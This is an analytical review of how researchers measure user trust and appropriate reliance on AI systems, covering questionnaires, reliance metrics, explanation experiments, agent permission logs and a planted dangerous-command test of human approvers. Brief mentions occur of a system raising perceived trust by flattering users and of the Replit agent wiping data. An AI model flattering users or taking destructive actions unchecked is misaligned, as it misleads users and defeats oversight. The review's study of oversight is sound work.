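The 1,485 American participants each watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one stated that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants filled in the scale after each video.

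The researchers then used *confirmatory factor analysis*, which tests whether a proposed number of underlying attitudes, or factors, can account for the correlations among the twelve answers. They compared a one-factor model with one that separates trust from distrust:

| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Trust and distrust separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
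| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model misses all three thresholds. The two-factor model fits much better but still misses the first by a wide margin, so it does not fully describe the answers.

Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of the near-perfect opposition in the original study. Even this figure overstates how closely they mirror each other, because it combines people who watched good and bad systems. Everyone's trust falls and distrust rises when the AI is terrible. A correlation across groups splits into two parts:

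$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)} + r_b\sqrt{ab},$$

where $r_w$ is the typical correlation within the groups, $r_b$ is the correlation between the group averages, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of variation in the two scores that lie between groups. Here, good or bad behavior accounted for 45% of the variation in trust and 41% in distrust. With only two groups moving in opposite directions, $r_b$ is −1. Solving for $r_w$ gives about −0.47. So among people who saw equally good AI, knowing someone's trust says only a moderate amount about their distrust.

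The two scores also related differently to emotion. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings were more closely tied to distrust. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report two averages and not to combine them. These three imaginary chatbot users show what a single score can hide:

| User | Trust | Distrust | Single score |
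|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it for poems but checks every scientific reference | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Has mild doubts about everything it does | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Has never used it and answers "not at all" throughout | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

A company would want to treat these people differently. The person who checks the chatbot's answers often may already be using it sensibly, while the newcomer has no basis for an opinion yet.

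The two factors may reflect how the statements are worded. Every distrust statement is negative and every trust statement is positive, and people sometimes misread or skim negative statements. That alone can make the negative statements cluster together, as it has in usability questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that theory also supports the distinction between trust and distrust. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because the scale has no positively worded statement about distrust. Under either explanation, a single average is a poor summary of the responses.

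The scale distinguished good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. But the bad chatbot said the sky is brown, an error so obvious that few buyers would need a questionnaire to reject it. The participants also only watched the systems and had nothing at stake, although under both theories trust matters where people are vulnerable.

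### Shorter scales and newer ones

Some alternatives are very short, such as one Hoffman and colleagues describe that covers little more than whether people trust the automation and are prepared to rely on it. Their own recommended scale, for AI that explains its decisions, takes most of its statements from earlier questionnaires. They advise giving it repeatedly during an experiment because trust can change after every surprise, though most scales treat it as fixed.

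The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) measures how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. These are closer to Lee and See's process and performance than to the suspicion in the Jian scale's negative statements. TOAST is useful to developers because they can improve the documentation if users report poor understanding, or the system if users report poor performance. But someone can understand a system, think it performs well and still refuse to depend on it for anything important.

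The Trust in AI Scale is longer, with 30 statements in six groups that cover qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used this scale and TOAST's two sets of questions in an experiment with 418 people in Britain. Participants reviewed an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions and rated their trust in each assessment, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy.

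The participants hardly distinguished between these ratings, which in theory measure three different things: an attitude, a property of the system and a statistical estimate. The correlations between the ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. Quick ratings like these may mostly record a general impression of how good the answer looks.

The long questionnaire had a different weakness, in that its scores barely reflected differences in the AI's accuracy. Ventura and colleagues divided the lesions into five sets, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set people saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their ratings of individual assessments, but only 0.2% of the variation in the final questionnaire scores. The average score also hardly changed during the task, falling from 3.93 to 3.89 out of 5. Fifteen cases may be too few to change a general attitude. Still, a buyer who compares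 two decent systems after a short trial could easily get the same trust score for both, even if one makes noticeably more mistakes.

### Do the answers predict what people do?

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared people's trust scores with their decisions. They asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to publish assessments of factual claims, such as the claim that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories. An AI system labeled each of eight claims true or false and said how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents it had used, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. Afterward they rated ten statements about the system, including "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims".

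People with higher trust scores followed the AI more often, with a correlation of $r = 0.425$. Trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed it ($0.425^2 = 0.181$). The slope appears to mean that agreement was about nine percentage points higher, or less than one extra claim out of eight, for every ten more points of trust on a scale from 10 to 50.

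Only part of the other 82% is evidence against the questionnaire, because eight yes-or-no decisions are a noisy measure of anyone's habits. If a person follows the AI on each claim with a probability of 0.55, chance alone gives their total a standard deviation of about 1.4 claims. The choice was also an imperfect test of trust, because a careful person might trust the system and still do more research before publishing.

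Some of the rest probably reflects how people checked the answers. All but three participants opened at least one document, and those with less trust used the documents more. People could also judge each claim on its merits, and they followed 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Everyone saw the same claims, so this doesn't explain why one person followed the AI more often than another, but it shows that people weren't simply acting on a general attitude. People filled in the questionnaire after making their decisions, so following the AI may have raised their trust, and trust may also have led them to follow it.

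The positive overall correlation also conflicts with the results for the separate groups. Warren and colleagues showed three groups of participants different kinds of explanation and report a negative correlation between trust and agreement in every group: −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The overall figure could then be positive only if the groups had very different averages, but their averages were similar. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives average trust scores between 32.0 and 33.9, and agreement ranged only from 52% to 58%. By the formula that splits a correlation into within-group and between-group parts, differences this small could shift the overall figure by only about 0.01.

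The published correlations therefore can't all describe the same two scores. An error in reversing the negative statements might explain this, but simply changing the signs within the groups would give an overall correlation of about 0.3, not 0.425. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 18% is a tentative estimate.

The two versions also use different names for what the questionnaire measures. Warren and colleagues call it "subjective trust", while the reprint calls it "subjective reliance" because several of the ten statements are about whether people would depend on the system. The new name is reasonable, but it makes the weak relationship more striking, since even answers about relying on the system left most of the differences in actual reliance unexplained.

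Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between people's ratings and their behavior in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. People rated a consistently wrong assistant at only 2.5 out of 7, but in the first experiment they still followed it on 61% of the final questions.

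For that last conversation, the researchers had picked the question each student was least sure of. Someone with no idea of the answer may follow poor advice because they have nothing better, which fits Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trusting and acting. The 61% is imprecise because the group had only 37 students, but it is far too high for a low trust score to suggest that people will ignore the system.

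*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews other cases in which trust and reliance didn't change together. In one study, people relied more on a system when a task became complex and uncertain, although their trust stayed the same. In another, radiologists rated identical advice less favorably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much. A product team that wants to know whether people use its system well has to observe their decisions, for example by recording whether they accept wrong answers.

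### NIST's attempt to model trust

The most direct official proposal to calculate user trust came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a 2021 draft, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8332), Brian Stanton and Theodore Jensen argued that people would not adopt AI just because it met technical requirements, since users decide for themselves whether to trust it.

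One model of user trust combines a user's general potential to trust with how trustworthy that user perceives a system to be for a particular task. Perceived trustworthiness depends on how usable the system is and on nine technical characteristics, including accuracy, reliability, security and privacy. The model weights each characteristic by its importance to the task. For example, a patient would expect far more accuracy from a cancer diagnosis than a listener would from a music recommendation.

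The weighting is an advantage over the Jian scale, which uses the same questions for a music player and a medical device. But the draft was an untested proposal. If people can barely distinguish trust from accuracy, as in the skin-lesion experiment, they may not be able to give nine ratings that mean different things. The model also describes perceptions, which a system can improve without becoming better, for example by flattering its users.

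NIST appears never to have issued a final version. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists characteristics of trustworthy AI but contains no formula for a user's trust. The framework therefore emphasizes properties that an evaluator can examine without asking users how they feel.

National surveys come closer to measuring the general potential to trust in NIST's model than trust in a given product. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly. They finished collecting answers in January 2025, before the release of today's leading models, and respondents may have had anything from a chatbot to a hiring tool in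 mind. General attitudes carry over to particular systems to some extent. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, people's propensity to trust AI, measured before they saw the skin-lesion system, was among the most consistent predictors of how they rated it. But the statistical models that included it rarely explained more than a third of the variation, so a country's survey results are a weak guide to whether its people will trust a particular system.

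## How is it measured whether people rely on a system when they should?

Researchers watch people make decisions with a system's advice and compare their decisions with the right answers, because a questionnaire can't show whether someone accepts the system's wrong answers. They also need to know whether the advice affected the decision, because a person who agrees with a correct system may have already known the answer.

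### Deciding twice

In the standard experiment, a participant commits to an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Researchers call this a *judge-advisor system*, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) limits its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person and the AI initially disagree, because initial agreement doesn't clearly show reliance.

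Two widely used measures come from Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023). *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the reverse. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formal definitions, which amount to

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where only the AI was right at first}},$$

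$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where only the person was right at first}}.$$

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with an AI's advice, and each one has a right answer, approve or refuse:

| Before the advice | Applications | What the officer then did | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Kept the answer | 50 |
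| Both wrong | 10 | Kept the answer | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | Switched in 21 | 21 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | Kept the answer in 4 | 4 |

The officer's RAIR is 21/30, or 0.70, and their RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. Alone, the officer would have been right 60% of the time and the AI 80%. With the AI's advice, the officer was right 75% of the time, so the advice helped, but the bank would have gotten more correct decisions by letting the AI decide.

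With these 100 applications, the final accuracy is

$$0.50 + 0.30 \times \text{RAIR} + 0.10 \times \text{RSR}.$$

An officer who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1, an RSR of 0 and an accuracy of 80%, five points better than the officer who weighs the advice, without using any judgment. Perfect judgment would give 90%. Accuracy therefore can't show whether reliance is appropriate, at least when the AI is much better than the person. The second officer's result is common. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

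RAIR and RSR are also easy to misread separately. An officer who follows the AI in 70% of disagreements, chosen at random, has a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30. The officer in the example does only slightly better, following right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. The gap between those two rates,

$$\text{RAIR} - (1 - \text{RSR}),$$

is 10 percentage points here. It is zero for anyone who follows at random, always or never. A RAIR of 0.70 looks respectable until it appears beside the 60%.

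Simpler measures hide the problem. The *agreement fraction*, the share of final answers that match the AI's, is 87% for this officer. But in 60 of those 87 matches, the officer already agreed with the AI before the officer saw its advice.

### Bad luck or bad judgment?

RAIR and RSR grade each decision in hindsight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this mixes up different mistakes. If an AI is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case and the person has no better information, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Hindsight grading also treats cases where the person and the AI were almost equally likely to be right the same as cases where one was clearly more likely to be right.

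Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's on every case. This decision-maker knows how often each is right, given everything visible about the case, but doesn't know the outcome. The framework then needs four scores:

- The *rational baseline*, $R_0$, is the best score available by always following the same one, person or AI.
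- The *rational benchmark*, $R$, is the rational decision-maker's score when choosing case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark*, $R_m$, is the best score the rational decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The shortfall from the benchmark then splits in two:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}.$$

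*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong cases.

For the loan officer, $R_0$ is 80%. Assume for now that the application files contain enough information to tell who is right in every disagreement, so $R$ is 90%. The officer followed the AI in 27 of the 40 disagreements. A rational decision-maker limited to 27 would use all of them where the AI was right and keep the officer's answer in the other 13, of which 10 were right. That gives $50 + 27 + 10 = 87$, so $R_m$ is 87%. The reliance loss is 3/10, or 0.3, and the discrimination loss is 12/10, or 1.2. (They add up to more than 1 because the officer scored below the baseline.)

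The officer lost 12 of the 15 points by misjudging which advice to take. Urging the officer to trust the AI more would address only the other three. The officer who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, because someone who accepts everything makes no choices among cases.

The files probably don't settle every disagreement. Suppose that the only useful clue is whether the applicant runs a farm, a business this officer knows well. Twelve of the disagreements are about farms, and the officer is right in eight of them. In the other 28, the AI is right in 26. The rational policy is to trust the officer on farms and the AI on everything else, which gets $50 + 8 + 26 = 84$ decisions out of 100 right. This policy still accepts wrong advice twice and rejects right advice four times. A measure based on hindsight would count these six cases as failures of reliance,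 though nobody with the same information could have done better.

The drawback is that an evaluator has to estimate the benchmark. If every case is a different document, the evaluator can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on a given kind of case. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit for the benchmark by treating the observed results as if they were predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which makes people's judgment look worse than it was, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

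### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three well-known experiments, and in each it changed what the results seemed to mean.

In a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their accuracy improved as the AI gave them more help. But the AI was so much better at the task that even the rational decision-maker gained little from people's answers, so the study was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. The framework was still useful for comparing the kinds of help. Telling people the AI's accuracy and showing them a heatmap of important words produced similar reliance loss, but people who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI's advice.

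Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided the first problem by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, on questions from the American law school admission test. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations didn't improve the teams' results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Warnings to be more skeptical of the AI in general, which Bansal and colleagues' suspicion might lead a designer to add, would therefore leave most of the loss in place.

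In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the question, while others followed the two-step method and made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer therefore seems to change how people use the advice. If a product shows its advice straight away, people's reliance on it may be worse than a two-step experiment would suggest.

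The framework handles only a choice between two answers. It doesn't cover a person who values a house at $300,000, hears $400,000 from an AI, and settles on $350,000. Discrimination loss can also have two causes, misjudging the AI or misjudging oneself, which call for different remedies.

### Twelve birds

Designers often hope that explanations will help people tell good advice from bad. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested this with 274 people and 12 photographs of birds. Participants named the species with the help of reference pictures, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The researchers had the AI get seven of the 12 photographs (58%) right, to match people's unaided accuracy.

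One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the AI (a *feature-based* explanation), a third saw the two most similar photographs from its training data (*example-based*), and a fourth saw both. The last column of the table is the gap between the two following rates, calculated from the published averages:

| Explanation | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Gap |
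|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% | 30 points |
| Feature-based | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% | 17 points |
| Example-based | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 28 points |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% | 23 points |

No style of explanation did better than no explanation. People who saw examples accepted more correct advice than people who saw features, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the second difference runs from 1.0 to 24.6 points, so its size is very uncertain. A product team that reported only RAIR would have concluded that examples work. Together, the two differences suggest that examples mostly made people more willing to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong.

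In every group, the average final accuracy was higher than both the people's initial accuracy and the AI's, but much of this apparent teamwork was the AI helping people who were worse than it at identifying birds. When Casolin and colleagues separated people by ability, those who started below the AI's level had improved in all four groups. Those who started at or above it improved only in the group with no explanation, and the evidence for that was weak.

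Casolin and colleagues also noticed a flaw in the way Schemmer and colleagues pool everyone's decisions. Suppose the AI is right in three cases. One participant starts with a wrong answer in one of them and refuses to switch, while another starts with wrong answers in the other two and switches both times. Pooling gives a RAIR of 2/3, but the average of the two people's own scores is 1/2, because pooling gives more weight to the participant who made more initial mistakes. Averaging by person fixes this, but anyone who never disagreed with the AI then has an undefined score of 0/0. Casolin and colleagues set such scores to 50% by convention.

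The effect of explanations varies between experiments. In Schemmer and colleagues' own study, which used text and had only two possible answers, feature-based explanations raised RAIR and did not significantly change RSR. In the bird experiment, people who saw features had the lowest RAIR of any group.

Mishra and colleagues found a clearer case of information persuading people without improving their judgment. They asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with an AI that combined a photograph with the car's specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments from each source. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or not, so agreement didn't indicate that its advice was more reliable. Seeing the assessments agree still made participants follow the advice more, but seeing them disagree didn't change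 their decisions.

Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often would tend to raise accuracy even if people were no better at judging its advice. Mishra and colleagues could distinguish better judgment from more frequent agreement only because they counted right and wrong advice separately.

Explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference in easy mazes. In hard mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer paid more. If people weigh the effort of checking against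 what is at stake, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, the same system will produce different reliance scores in a paid online study and in a hospital.

### Twenty-two studies, three ways of counting

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research that measures appropriate reliance by what people do. The review covers 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025, selected from 729 search results. It found three views of what to count.

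Ten studies take the *traditional* view, which looks only at the AI's advice and the final answer. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, even if the person would have given the same wrong answer alone. Another ten take the *appropriateness* view of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at first. The choice makes a large difference for the loan officer:

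| View | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 16 of 20 (80%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Appropriateness | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The officer has a serious problem with overreliance and hardly any with underreliance on the traditional view, but the two problems are closer in size on the appropriateness view. Anyone comparing overreliance rates from two studies needs to check which cases each study includes in the denominator.

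The remaining two studies take the *dominance* view, which asks whether the technology pushes people toward better or worse decisions. It uses odds in place of shares. Casolin and colleagues give the formula for *automation bias* as

$$\frac{d}{N-d} \times \frac{N-k}{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $d$ is the number in which the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and $k$ is the number in which they kept it. A value above 1 means that the AI's errors usually won. For the officer, $N$ is 100, $d$ is 6 and $k$ is 4, so the value is about 1.5. A matching formula for right advice gives about 0.37, where a value below 1 means that the AI's influence was usually good. Casolin and colleagues point out that these odds measure the same effects as RSR and RAIR, and chose the simpler shares for their own study.

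The terminology is also confusing because the same behavior can have different names. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

Attempts to improve reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Reliance improved with *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can see or accept the advice, and with the offer of a second opinion. Harder tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance worse. Several kinds of explanation had no effect, and neither did showing how uncertain the AI was.

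The evidence also comes from a narrow range of situations. Twenty of the 22 studies used people with no special expertise, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. About half the studies acknowledge that their participants or tasks were a poor match for real decisions. Nearly all used tasks with fixed right answers, which generated text often lacks, and few followed people long enough to see their reliance change. The studies are good evidence that people often fail to tell right advice from wrong, but they are a weak basis for predicting how a radiologist or a programmer will use a particular product.

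### What usage logs record

Companies that run AI products can observe experienced users doing their own work. The companies' logs may record how often users accept an output, edit it, override it or let the system act without asking first. The largest published set of such figures for agents is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers both the company's programming agent Claude Code and agents that customers built on its models.

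During the study, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

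Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and in 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. But other interruptions had little to do with errors. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the change is, with a subheading stating that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

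The figures don't show whether users were right to give the agent extra freedom. The people who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent worked well, since disappointed users leave. They may also attempt harder projects, which need more interruptions. Some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a default setting that annoyed them, as Anthropic acknowledges. Most importantly, the approval figures don't measure whether the unchecked actions were right.

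Figures from the company's staff come closer to measuring whether reliance is justified, because they include both the amount of supervision and the results. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent was succeeding more often, less supervision was probably justified. However, Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and an average can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

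Among agents built by customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The drop could mean that people relax when they should be careful, but it could also reflect the number of steps, since nobody can approve every action in a task with hundreds of them. Claude classified these cases too, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower.

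### A 97% acceptance rate

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On its own, this figure is compatible with almost any quality of supervision. If $c$ is the share of requests that are safe, the acceptance rate is

$$A = c \times a_{\text{safe}} + (1-c) \times a_{\text{unsafe}},$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ and $a_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the shares of safe and unsafe requests that the user accepts. The log gives $A$, but appropriate reliance depends on the other two rates.

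If 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, a careful user accepts the 970 safe ones and rejects the other 30. A careless user who rejects 30 at random catches only about one unsafe request on average, yet both users have an acceptance rate of 97%. A better agent also raises this rate without any change in the user, because it makes fewer requests that deserve rejection.

Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people accept unsafe requests. The vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

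The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. The company also published the result to support replacing these requests with an automatic check. If the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject is a fair comparison, the testers weren't simply clicking at random. Still, the result is strong evidence that a high acceptance rate can coexist with very poor detection, and the drop during long sessions fits what the software developer Simon Willison calls "confirmation fatigue".

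The same users who approve 97% of Claude Code's individual actions reject 39% of its plans. They may think harder about plans, which are rarer and easier to understand than commands. But users may also reject a good plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't prove that they found an error.

Edits are ambiguous for the same reason. A user who rewrites a paragraph may be correcting a false statement or just changing the tone, and a user who accepts it unedited may or may not have checked it.

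Logs are more informative when a company links them to later outcomes. Nkoom (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, proposes this for websites that recommend homes. If buyers act on most recommendations but find when they visit that the homes don't suit them, they are probably relying on the system too much. If they also rarely open the explanations, they probably aren't checking the recommendations. This proposal hasn't been tested, and buyers might visit a home they have doubts about to check it.

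### Why agents need a different test

The two-step experiment is hard to apply to agents. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without a first answer from the person, but people usually give an agent a task because they don't want to do it themselves. A programmer who had to write the code first would have no reason to use the agent.

It is also unclear what counts as one piece of advice when the system is an agent. An agent may take 200 actions, most of them harmless, and the user's important decision may be when to look. Someone who ignores 199 actions and stops the one that would delete a database has relied on the agent very well, but would look in the log like a user who hardly ever checks. A user can also fail despite constant supervision, by approving every action individually, including the deletion. In the two-step experiment, nothing happens until the person gives a final answer, whereas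 the Replit agent had already wiped the data before its user knew there was anything to decide.

Many agent tasks have no single right answer. A user may accept most of a long report but quietly drop one section, which is neither fully following the system's output nor rejecting it.

An evaluator can estimate how often a user rejects wrong actions, and how often they reject correct ones, by auditing a sample of real decisions. Suppose a user approved 970 actions and rejected 30. An expert checks all 30 rejected actions and finds that ten were wrong, then checks 100 of the approved actions and finds two wrong, which suggests about 19 wrong actions among the 970. The user therefore caught ten of about 29 wrong actions, or roughly 34%, and rejected about 2% of the correct ones.

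The 34% is very imprecise. With two errors in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The user may have approved between 2 and 68 wrong actions, and so caught between 13% and 83% of the errors. Auditing more actions narrows the range, but this takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. Planting errors takes less of it and gives a more precise rate, but only for the kinds of error the evaluator thought to plant. For example, a user who would refuse an obviously destructive command might still approve a refund to the wrong customer.

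## What do people want after an error, and does repair restore trust?

After users discover that a system has made an error, whether they keep relying on it may depend on how bad the error was, how the system repairs it and what the system tells them. Most research on this has used simple forecasting models, written chatbot scenarios or robots, and little so far has used AI agents.

### Betting against a better forecaster

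People may give up on a system after seeing its mistakes, even if those mistakes are smaller than their own. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency and tested it in five experiments with 2,367 people.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read the applications of past students and predicted each student's percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group first saw how well their own predictions did on 15 students, a second saw how well the model did, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would set their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

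Choosing the model would have earned them more, $1.78 on average compared with $1.38. But people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's predictions. The effect was weaker in a different task, ranking US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Among people who saw both sets of results, the effect size was 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the largest airline experiment, calculated from the published test statistics on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

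After the first experiment, participants guessed how often each forecaster came within five percentiles:

| What people had seen | Their guess for the model | Their guess for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate, from the average payments | 18% | 14% |

Every group overestimated both forecasters. People who had seen the model's results gave lower and more accurate estimates of its performance, so some of their loss of trust was justified. But those who had seen only the model's results wrongly rated it below themselves, because they had no similar record of their own errors. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model's results were about equally confident in the model and the human, but mostly bet on the human.

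No group saw a model that made no errors, so the experiments can't separate the effect of seeing errors from the effect of seeing any results at all.

### What later studies changed

People often favor the algorithm before they see any errors. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 189 South Korean investors identical advice, attributed to either human experts or an AI system. Average trust was 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. This agrees with the 2015 results, in which people who hadn't seen how the model performed were more confident in it than in the human. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, the way researchers describe the human and the algorithm can also affect which one people prefer.

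Giving people some control can reduce the aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran three more forecasting studies with paid participants and found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly.

As *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* explains, some researchers use "algorithm aversion" only when the algorithm is recognizably the better choice, while others use it for any general disapproval of algorithms. Only the narrower definition describes a mistake, because abandoning a bad system is appropriate.

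People may also forgive humans more easily than algorithms because they expect humans to improve. In the 2015 experiments, participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, and *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites later research on the same doubt. The doubt was reasonable for a fixed formula. If this doubt is a major cause of aversion, showing users that a developer has fixed an error might do more to restore trust than showing them a good average record.

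### Eight qualities of a repair

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked what people want an agent to do once it has caused harm. They first had 20 people with programming skills compare pairs of repair plans and explain their choices. From the explanations, the researchers drew up eight qualities:

- comprehensiveness, or how fully the plan deals with all the harm
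- focus on the main problem, without unnecessary changes
- likelihood of success
- speed
- long-term resolution, or preventing the same harm from happening again
- avoiding side harms
- communication with the people affected
- autonomy, or respect for the user's choices

Another 230 people then rated plans from 1 to 5 on each quality and chose the plan they would want, which produced 1,130 paired judgments. A language model wrote the harm scenarios and the plans.

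Li and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how each quality affected the choice when the other seven ratings stayed the same. An extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and an extra point for focus by about 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered the odds by about 27%. The other five qualities had no statistically significant effect.

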